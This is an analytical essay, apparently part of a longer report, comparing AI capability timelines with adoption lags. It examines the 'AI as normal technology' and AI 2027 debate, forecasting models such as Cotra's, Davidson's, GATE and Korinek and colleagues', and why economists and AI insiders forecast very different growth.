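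People still do much of the work of installing AI. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere in 2025 to adapt its models to their work. Tracking how many hours of such help each new customer needs could show whether AI is taking over the installation. If the hours fell sharply while customers gave AI larger jobs, the argument that more capable AI would spread faster would have much better support than it has now.

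AI might also spread without the slow work of reorganising existing companies. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Newman suggests that new firms, countries with few rules, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. But a new firm still has to find customers, which takes time even when it grows very quickly. A firm that starts with 0.1 per cent of a market and doubles its share every year needs nine years to reach half the market, or four and a half if it doubles every six months.

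Waymo never had to persuade a taxi company to change, but six years after opening its first paid driverless service to the public, it was serving only 14 cities. Software firms can grow faster because they don't need cars or depots. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where someone has to build robots or refit factories.

### How far AI can improve inside a laboratory

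All of this assumes that very capable AI exists, and the two sides disagree most about how it could be developed. Their joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, including learning and adapting to new situations. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company can't develop this in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, which a company could do before the public had used the results.

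Both sides use the example of self-driving cars, which have had to learn slowly and safely on real roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the cars' slow learning is therefore a weakness of current AI rather than a fundamental limit, and that future systems may need far fewer examples.

One reader of the reply, who teaches people to ride motorcycles, doubted that learning from few examples explains this. Learners seem to come to the first lesson with useful abilities, perhaps from evolution, that engineers may find hard to copy. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that AI must keep learning slowly. A better learner needs to see a rare event fewer times, but it may still have to wait for the first one, and that limit seems harder to avoid. If a kind of accident occurs once in 100 million miles, somebody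 has to drive roughly that far to find out about it, unless a simulation happens to include it.

AI research has fewer delays of this kind, since most of it happens on computers. Narayanan discussed the possibility of AI improving itself in a July speech, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said his framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement caused a sharp break with the past. At one extreme, self-improvement means that a model suggests thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that score better, which he regards as an old technique. At the other, it means that AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects AI to get much better soon at what a computer can check, such as its own speed, but not at creative work, which nobody knows how to score.

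Narayanan also used software engineering to show why automating part of a job may achieve little. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build and then testing, installing and maintaining it. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If *p* is one third, writing code twice as fast makes the whole job 1.2 times as fast, and even writing it instantly makes the job only 1.5 times as fast.

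Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. Lifland and colleagues mention a METR study that found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. If coding were a third of AI research, a factor of 4 would speed up the research by only a third. In the joint article, the *AI 2027* authors agree that automating part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck, so progress does not speed up dramatically. But they expect AI eventually to do every part, and then the only limits in the formula would be computing power and the time that experiments take.

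The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can improve a great deal inside a laboratory when a computer or an expert can check its answers. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did not require hospitals or insurers to adopt anything. Reliability has improved much less. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks and they are always the same ones, a company can give it those, but if its failures are unpredictable, the company has to check all of its work.

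That result fits the view that AI needs real use to become dependable, but doesn't prove it. The team measured consistency with automated tests, so AI companies could presumably train models to do better on similar ones. Perhaps the companies had put more effort into accuracy. Newman suggests that a superhuman AI programmer might also have learned planning skills that help it in other work. If so, success at tasks that are easy to check would eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

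### What the two sides agreed on, and what happened in 2026

The joint article grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that, until it did, AI would remain a normal technology, spreading gradually as each industry came to trust it. They also agreed on several points that can already be compared with events.

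| What both sides expected | How it looked in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: models reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September |
| AI could still fail at simple chores, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Open, though reliability was improving slowly |
| AI would probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | Already wrong, if mathematics counts as science |
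| People would probably still do most work in early 2029 | Correct so far |

Both sides were wrong about new discoveries, so that mistake doesn't settle the argument between them. But it does count against any view that relies on AI having to spread through the economy before it can go beyond what people already know. The last row favours neither side, since both expected what it describes.

Their forecasts differ enormously beyond 2029. At the time of the article, three *AI 2027* authors had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

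Narayanan and Kapoor also said that their normal-technology view will have failed if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" within a decade. A company that built strong AGI in 2030 but did not release it would not meet this condition. Its success would still refute their claim that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory, but it would not settle whether AI would then spread slowly.

They gave an earlier warning sign in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. In 2026, people close to the industry thought this was near. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the leading companies would automate large parts of their research and engineering. In May, Anthropic's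 co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that developers might soon build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. These are forecasts, and Narayanan's two extremes show how easily people could disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had happened.

The joint article contains no equivalent test for the *AI 2027* authors, but the dates in their scenario can be checked against events. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. The authors also revised their own forecasts as evidence came in. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario, they moved their dates for a superhuman programmer later during 2025, and two of the three authors moved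 theirs earlier again at the start of 2026.

Their clearest misses were about how people would respond. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The largest error was about AI's prominence in public opinion, which had not changed on the survey measure they chose. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had a similar record. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate and say he conceded that its social ones were mostly wrong. A forecaster's good record on capability is therefore a poor reason to trust their forecasts of adoption. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so they now leave out some of the obstacles in dispute.

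### Which barriers greater intelligence could remove

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "barriers to adoption" as one thing. Some barriers are largely mental work that nobody has done yet, which a more capable AI could do. Others involve waiting, building or getting permission.

| Barrier | What a more capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered data and unwritten knowledge | Connect the systems, question the staff and learn on the job | Permission to see the data |
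| Organisations designed around people | Redesign the work, or run a new firm | Winning customers and raising money |
| Proof that a product is safe | Design better products and better studies | Waiting for the results |
| Construction | Improve designs and schedules, and eventually control robots | Permits, materials and building time |
| A legal ban | Help people argue for repeal | The ban, until lawmakers change it |

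Someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 could therefore reasonably forecast a lag of a year or two for bookkeeping and more than a decade for new drugs. In the speech, Narayanan gave drug development as his main example, because clinical trials can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it takes ten, an AI that found the drug in a day would cut the total from 14 years to ten. It might also choose drugs that are more likely to work, so fewer trials would fail, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years. Simulated patients could replace some trials once regulators had compared enough simulations with real results to trust them.

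Construction falls in between. Better planning can shorten a project, and robots could eventually do much of the labour. But the robots, and the factories that make them, would take time to build. Even after a capable system appeared, the delay would shrink only over several rounds of investment.

The two sides disagree most about what intelligence can do against legal bans. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that some people are far more persuasive than others, so there is no reason to think the most persuasive have reached the limit.

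An AI may not need superhuman persuasion where officials already have something to gain. Utah, for example, allowed a trial of AI prescription renewals without such persuasion. Voters who reject a data centre because of their electricity bills are harder to persuade, though a more capable AI could design one that uses less power, or the company could offer to pay the bills.

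## How timeline and takeoff models represent adoption delays

AI has to exist before it can change the economy, so a forecast of its economic impact is the sum of two others:

impact date = capability date + lag

The lag ends when AI has had a stated effect, such as raising a country's output by 10 per cent. Forecasters are uncertain about both terms, and adding uncertain numbers can give surprising results.

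Suppose a capability will arrive in either 2028 or 2036, and its impact will follow either 3 or 15 years later. The two dates are equally likely, as are the two lags, and the lag doesn't depend on the date. The impact is then equally likely to come in 2031, 2039, 2043 or 2051. The mean impact date is 2041, which is the mean capability date (2032) plus the mean lag (9 years). The capability has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, but the impact has only a 25 per cent chance of coming by then, because it requires both the early date and the short lag. Two people who agree about the dates and lags could therefore give different percentages for "AI by 2035" if one means the capability and the other means its impact.

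The mean impact date is always the mean capability date plus the mean lag, but medians generally don't add up this way. Suppose the capability date is equally likely to be 2028, 2030 or 2045, and the lag is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 20 years. The medians, 2030 and 3 years, add up to 2033, but the median impact date is 2046, because four of the nine possible combinations give 2033 or earlier and the other five give 2046 or later. Most published timelines are medians, and many have a long tail of late dates, so adding a typical lag to a median timeline can give a date that is much too early.

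The lag may also depend on when the capability arrives. In the first example, this leaves the mean unchanged but makes a large difference to the chance of an early impact:

| Relation between date and lag | Possible impact dates | Mean | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2031, 2039, 2043, 2051 | 2041 | 25% |
| Early capability always brings the short lag | 2031, 2051 | 2041 | 50% |
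| Early capability always brings the long lag | 2039, 2043 | 2041 | 0% |

An earlier capability could come with either a shorter or a longer adoption delay. Rapid progress could produce both an early capability and AI that is good at installing itself. Slow adoption could also delay the capability by leaving AI companies with less money for computing power. On the other hand, firms will be less prepared for a capability that arrives early than for one that arrives in 2036.

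### Models that date a capability

Many of the best-known quantitative models estimate only when a capability will arrive, and leave out the delay before it is adopted. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computing power, because they get more out of the same chips. Researchers call the combined measure "effective compute". If a developer has twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as large. The report's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

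Cotra's calculation has no parameter for adoption. If every company took ten years longer to start using AI, her date would change only if slower sales left developers with less to spend on training. This is easy to miss because her milestone is called transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined as AI that has already changed the economy. Her date of 2050 is roughly when a developer could afford to train a system capable of changing the economy that much.

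In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) modelled takeoff, which is how fast AI advances once it does part of the research itself. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow less than a year later.

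The model uses the gap in effective compute between AI that can do a fifth of all tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing it would take four years. But AI that can do a fifth of all tasks can also do some AI research, so growth speeds up. If growth averaged about 22-fold a year, the gap would close in three years.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the report, defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By "readily" Davidson means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that an organisation could do the necessary engineering and rearrange its work within a year. This is the model's only allowance for adoption. The definition doesn't require any organisation to have made these changes, so adding the full year to the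 AGI date gives only the date by which willing organisations could have finished.

Some adoption delays also count as missing capability under this definition. If connecting an AI system to an insurer's records takes three years, AI can't yet readily do the insurer's work, however intelligent it is. In a model that defined capability as success in a laboratory, the same obstacle would lengthen the adoption lag instead. Adding a historical lag of several decades to Davidson's dates would therefore count part of the delay twice.

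The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025 and since updated, focuses on AI research inside the leading company. In the model, AI automates coding first and then the judgement about which experiments are worth running, after which it improves itself with little human help. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo now expects around mid-2028.

These dates depend directly on adoption inside the company, but not on adoption outside it. Suppose the remaining research would take people 24 months and AI makes it three times as fast. If the company uses the AI immediately, the research takes eight months. If the company first needs six months to reorganise, it does six months of research at the human pace and the remaining 18 months' worth in another six, so it finishes after 12 months, four months later than if it had used the AI immediately. If hospitals took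 six months longer to adopt the same AI, the research would not finish any later.

### GATE, where use follows ability

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, also calculates economic growth. In it, investment pays for computing power, which trains AI that can do more tasks. The AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. An imaginary "social planner" makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time.

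The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), uses this formula for the share of tasks that AI can do:

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute behind the best AI, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated. Automation picks up once C passes C₀ and is complete when C reaches T. If f₀ is 10 per cent and T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 22.5 per cent of all tasks.

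A delay in adoption should make the use of AI start later without changing its abilities. Widening the distance between C₀ and T while keeping T fixed does not represent such a delay. It makes automation more gradual, but automation then starts at a lower level of compute and still finishes at the same level.

GATE has no parameter for adoption delays, such as the time it takes to sign contracts, retrain staff or get licences. Once AI can do a task, the planner can assign it as many "digital workers" as the available computing power allows. The paper suggests that a later version could include rules that reserve some jobs, such as lawyer and judge, for people.

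The frictions in GATE slow down investment and the movement of workers instead. Building capital quickly costs more than building it slowly:

spending = new capital + a × (new capital)² / (2 × existing capital)

With the default value of *a*, one year, a country that spent the equivalent of its whole capital stock in a single year would get only 73 per cent of that amount in new capital. If it spent a tenth as much, it would waste about 5 per cent of the spending. Losses rise more steeply for computing hardware, because chip factories take about two years to build.

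*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the default model with a version that has three more frictions. In that version, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stall at 30 per cent of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

| | Default | With the three frictions |
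|---|---|---|
| World growth at partial automation | Can exceed 20% a year at 30% of tasks | 12% a year at 40% of tasks |
| When growth passes 30% a year | At roughly 50–70% of tasks | Around full automation |

GATE's default model projects that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that are more useful for showing how the parts of the economy interact than for their exact numbers.

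Critics objected that GATE doesn't explicitly model diffusion. Potlogea and Ho reply that someone who keeps adding bottlenecks may end up forcing the model to produce the result they want. That worry is reasonable for frictions nobody can measure, but surveys already measure adoption. Leaving adoption out amounts to assuming that firms use AI for everything it can do.

That assumption can have a large effect. In an example from the technical paper, where tasks depend on each other fairly strongly, unlimited labour for a third of all tasks multiplies the economy's effective labour by (1 − 1/3)⁻², or 2.25. If firms used AI for only half of those tasks, the multiplier would be (1 − 1/6)⁻², or 1.44. Halving adoption removes almost two-thirds of the gain, because the tasks that people still do limit how much the automated ones can add.

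### Models with a separate adoption curve

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats adoption as a separate variable. The model, which the Anthropic Institute published in September, covers the United States up to 2030. It divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and instances, such as reviewing a particular contract. AI may be able to help with a task while people still do most instances without it.

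Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity. The share of the economy's tasks that AI affects is *m*, the share of those tasks' instances in which people or firms actually use AI is *d*, and the gain on each instance, as a logarithm, is *a*. Labour earns about 60 per cent of national income, so the gain in total factor productivity is roughly:

0.6 × m × d × a

The researchers describe three scenarios. They do not consider these predictions and do not assign them probabilities. All figures are for the start of 2030.

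| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (*m*) | | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI (*d*) | | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
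| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than that because firms also build more capital, much of it computing equipment, to do the automated work.

Both *m* and *d* follow logistic curves. The curve for *d* starts at 10 per cent in mid 2026 and has a ceiling of 100 per cent, so its 2030 values determine κ, the speed of adoption. κ is about 0.23 a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 0.74 in the extreme one. At those speeds, *d* would take about 19, 9 and 6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Even in the modest scenario, AI spreads about twice as fast as electric motors did in American factories. In the substantial scenario, it spreads at close to the rate at which British firms have been adopting AI, although the British figures count firms that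 use any AI at all.

Slower adoption could cancel out most of the effect of better AI. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario but spread only as fast as electric motors did, *d* would be only about 14 per cent at the start of 2030. The productivity gain would be roughly 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.144 × 0.8, or 3.5 per cent, hardly more than in the substantial scenario.

Because *m* and *d* are always multiplied together, output figures can't separate their effects. AI that affects 60 per cent of tasks and handles 20 per cent of the instances has the same effect as AI that affects 20 per cent of tasks and handles 60 per cent of the instances. If growth were weak in 2030, economists would need separate measurements to tell whether AI's capabilities were limited or firms were slow to adopt it.

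The formula separates capability from adoption, but the two are hard to measure separately. The starting value of *m*, 14 per cent, comes from a study of which tasks people already use Anthropic's Claude for at work. Tasks that AI could do but hardly anyone gives it count as zero, so the capability figure already includes some of the adoption delay. The starting values also imply that AI did 1.4 per cent of American work in mid-2026, far below the 5.7 per cent of work tasks that Todd reported for the end of 2025. These measures may not count the same thing, but if the true share is higher than 1.4 per cent, more of the change has already happened and less remains for the years to 2030.

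Delays can also arise after firms have adopted AI. In the extreme scenario, the same adoption leaves GDP 21 per cent higher if the economy has great difficulty adding capital and 43 per cent higher if it can add any amount at an unchanged cost.

An adoption curve is also part of a model of financial risk by Xupeng Chen, an engineer at New York University. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, asks under what conditions AI could cause a recession by reducing what workers earn and spend. He describes the model as a stress test, so its main output is a set of conditions rather than a date. The share of tasks that AI actually takes over is:

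technical capability × D / (1 + exp(−κ(t − t₀)))

The second factor is also a logistic curve, but its ceiling, D, is 80 per cent. Chen's middle estimate is that AI will eventually be technically able to do 60 per cent of tasks, so it would eventually do 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of them. He attributes the difference to the costs of checking AI's work, fitting it into organisations and dealing with liability.

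Chen argues that slow adoption gives institutions time to absorb the shock and that fast adoption makes a downward spiral more likely. This is plausible, but his short proof doesn't establish it. In one of his formulas, wider adoption lowers the rate of AI progress at which the spiral begins, which supports his claim. But in the equation he uses to test stability, wider adoption makes the economy return to equilibrium faster, which contradicts his conclusion.

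In a curve like this, raising κ while keeping the midpoint, t₀, fixed increases adoption after the midpoint but reduces it before. With a ceiling of 80 per cent, adoption five years before the midpoint is 18 per cent if κ is 0.25 but only 6 per cent if κ is 0.5. "Faster" adoption would then reduce AI's effect in the early years. Korinek and colleagues avoid this by making every scenario pass through the same value in mid-2026.

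### Letting adoption respond to capability

| Model | What it calculates | How it treats adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | When someone can afford to train transformative AI | Omits it |
| Davidson | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them | Constant: allows up to a year, within the definition of "readily" |
| AI Futures Project | When AI automates coding and then AI research | Omits it outside the developer |
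| *GATE* | World output and the share of tasks AI can do | Omits it: use follows ability without organisational delay |
| Korinek and colleagues | US output, wages and unemployment to 2030 | Fixed curve for each scenario |
| Chen | Whether labour's share of income stabilises or collapses | Fixed curve with a ceiling of 80% |

None of these models makes how fast firms adopt AI depend on what AI can do. GATE comes closest, because its planner uses more AI when AI improves, but it does so immediately, so there is no delay for better AI to shorten. Chen describes firms automating faster when demand falls, but his adoption curve depends only on time. The models therefore provide no evidence on whether more capable AI would spread faster.

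A simple version of the missing link would apply the formula for automating part of a job to the work of installing AI. If AI can do a share *p* of that work almost instantly, the speed of adoption becomes:

κ = κ₀ / (1 − p)

For example, suppose firms use AI for 10 per cent of the work it can do in mid 2026, and κ₀ is 0.5. At that speed they will reach 90 per cent in early 2035. Now suppose AI can do three-quarters of the installation work from the start of 2030. The speed rises to 2, and firms reach 90 per cent in spring 2031. The remaining quarter would be work AI can't speed up, such as waiting for approvals.

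If the same improvement came in 2033, firms would already be using AI for about 74 per cent of the work and would reach 90 per cent within seven months, instead of 16. The lag is shorter because ordinary adoption would have continued in the meantime. A model that adds the same lag to every possible capability date leaves out this effect.

### Mistaking one kind of date for another

A phrase such as "30 per cent of tasks" can mean different things in different models, so a gap between two growth figures does not necessarily show disagreement about how valuable AI is. In GATE, growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario has growth of 5.4 per cent, with AI affecting 30 per cent of tasks.

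Much of the difference could come from whether the models measure what AI can do or what people use it for. In GATE, a task counts as automated once AI can do it, and Potlogea and Ho note that full automation means AI could do every task, not that it does. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for only 40 per cent of the instances of the tasks it affects, so it does 12 per cent of all work. The models also differ in other ways, especially in how much the world invests in computing power, so adoption doesn't explain the whole gap.

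Even specialists describe capability models as if they were models of economic impact. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces Davidson's report as an investigation of how fast AI capabilities might transform the economy. Someone who read only that sentence could mistake his three-year figure for how long the economy would take to change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the opposite mistake. It describes the AI Impacts survey's date for full automation of labor, 2116, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question was only about feasibility. A reader who compared 2116 with a compute-based estimate in the 2030s could wrongly conclude that experts expect adoption to take about 80 years, even though both dates are for capabilities.

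Interactive versions of the models can encourage the same confusion. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which is based on the model by Korinek and colleagues, invites visitors to make predictions about AI capabilities and see the economy they imply. But capabilities alone don't determine the economy in the model. A visitor who predicted highly capable AI but entered a low figure for adoption would see a small economic effect.

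Dates from different models can't simply be joined into one timeline, because the models cover different things and make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project expects an Automated Coder around mid 2028, a date that is only about programming at one company. The extreme scenario, in which GDP is growing by 15.4 per cent a year by early 2030, assumes rapid adoption across the whole economy from 2026 onwards. The gap of about 18 months between the two dates is therefore not a prediction of how soon explosive growth will follow the Automated Coder.

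The curves of Korinek and colleagues provide a check on whether that assumption is coming true. By mid 2028, AI would be doing about 3 per cent of all American work in the modest scenario, 5 per cent in the substantial one and 12 per cent in the extreme one. If an Automated Coder arrived when the AI Futures Project forecast but AI's share of work, measured the same way, was still near 3 per cent, growth of 15 per cent by early 2030 would be very unlikely.

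## Why AI companies and economists forecast such different growth

People who work in AI commonly forecast growth of 15 per cent a year, which Korinek and colleagues reach only in their extreme scenario. Cunningham (2025) collected predictions for the decade to 2035 in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Most economists expected AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, while most AI insiders expected between 3 and 30. After ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make the economy 1 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, while an extra 30 points would make it about 13 times as large.

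A few insiders expect even faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take him to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, though two doublings in the decade would need growth of only about 15 per cent a year.

The two groups' forecasts could differ for three reasons. Insiders may be predicting when AI will be able to do something, while economists predict when the economy will make use of it. The two groups may also expect different capabilities. Or they may agree about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, but disagree about how much that would raise output.

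### What the forecasters assumed

| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Adoption follows historical patterns |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | AI affects many more tasks, or matches earlier technologies |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Businesses have already adopted AI widely |
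| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | People use AI for everything it can do |

The last two figures are total growth rates rather than additions to growth, but at that size it hardly matters.

The forecasts depend more on what people assumed about AI than on their profession. The economist Anton Korinek helped write both the forecast of 2.8 points and the one of 18. He and Suh reached 18 by modelling a scenario in which AI could do all work within 20 years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said he did not personally predict that American growth would average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

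Some of these forecasts do cover different stages of AI adoption. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after widespread adoption. Its researchers thought productivity booms usually start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses use the technology. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the boom would start around 2042, well after the decade Cunningham was comparing.

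Aghion and Bunel, by contrast, assume that the gains begin immediately. For their highest estimate, 1.3 points, they assume that AI will raise productivity growth from 2024 by as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. Electricity's gains had taken about 30 years to arrive. The two forecasts could put the gains nearly two decades apart, even though their figures in the table are almost the same.

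### One formula, two answers

Economists also disagree with each other by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula for the gain in total factor productivity over ten years:

gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs that AI companies and economists use in their forecasts. The last column of the table below shows how much of the tenfold gap comes from each input, calculated with logarithms because the inputs are multiplied together.

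| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

Nearly half of the gap comes from how much work the economists thought AI could do, and another third comes from how much of that work they thought firms could profitably hand over to it. Both sets of inputs are from 2024, and Aghion and Bunel relied on a study of what GPT-4 could do with additional software. Models have become much better and cheaper since then, so newer estimates of how much work AI can do, and how much of it firms can profitably hand over, would probably be higher.

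But no inputs could bring this formula's result close to the insiders' forecasts. Even if AI could do every task, firms automated them all and the cost fell to zero, total factor productivity would rise by 57 per cent over ten years, or 4.6 per cent a year, using Aghion and Bunel's labour share. They multiply such gains by about 1.5 to estimate growth in output per worker, which gives about 7 per cent a year.

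The formula is an approximation for small changes. It works well enough for a technology that makes some tasks 27 per cent cheaper, but it can't represent machines that replace workers entirely and help to build more machines. Using it therefore almost rules out a forecast of double-digit growth, whatever numbers an economist puts into it.

### Asking both groups the same questions

A better way to separate capability from impact is to ask economists and AI experts to forecast the economy assuming the same AI capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this with a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

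Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 similar to those the LEAP panel considered. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days and outperform any freelance programmer or paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

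The table combines policy researchers and people from the AI industry as "AI experts", as Karger and colleagues do in most of their analysis. Growth "by 2050" means average annual growth from 2045 to 2049.

| Scenario for 2030 | Economists: probability | AI experts: probability | Economists: growth by 2050 | AI experts: growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 38% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 47% | 46% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
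| Rapid | 14% | 16% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Economists gave a 61 per cent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, yet forecast economic growth of only 2.5 per cent for both 2030 and 2050. That is close to the recent average of 2.4 per cent, though higher than most official forecasts. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

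Economists and AI experts have almost identical expectations about AI, so these explain very little of the difference between their growth forecasts. Weighting each group's growth forecasts by its probabilities gives about 2.6 per cent for economists and 3.7 per cent for AI experts. If the economists adopted the AI experts' probabilities but kept their own growth forecasts, their figure would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. About 98 per cent of the gap therefore comes from what the groups think AI would do to the economy, though the calculation is rough because it mixes average probabilities with median growth forecasts.

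This comparison probably understates how far AI companies differ from economists. Only about half of the AI experts worked in the industry, and they were research and engineering staff rather than executives. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts in all, but only 147 completed the survey. The median also doesn't reflect the most optimistic forecasts. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 10 per cent by 2050, while a quarter of the economists forecast at least 4.5 per cent.

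Still, even the AI experts' median forecast of 5.3 per cent by 2050, which assumes rapid progress, is about half the low end of Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent. Part of the gap in Cunningham's collection is therefore between prominent people in AI and everyone else, including some of their own researchers.

### Whether the scenarios describe capability or use

Like the LEAP panel's scenarios, these scenarios describe what AI can do at an affordable cost, not how much people use it. A growth forecast for the rapid scenario therefore includes a guess about adoption. An economist who forecasts 3.5 per cent growth may think that firms will hardly use such AI, or that they will use it everywhere and gain little.

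Economists most often explained their forecasts of modest growth by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared it with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some doubted any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

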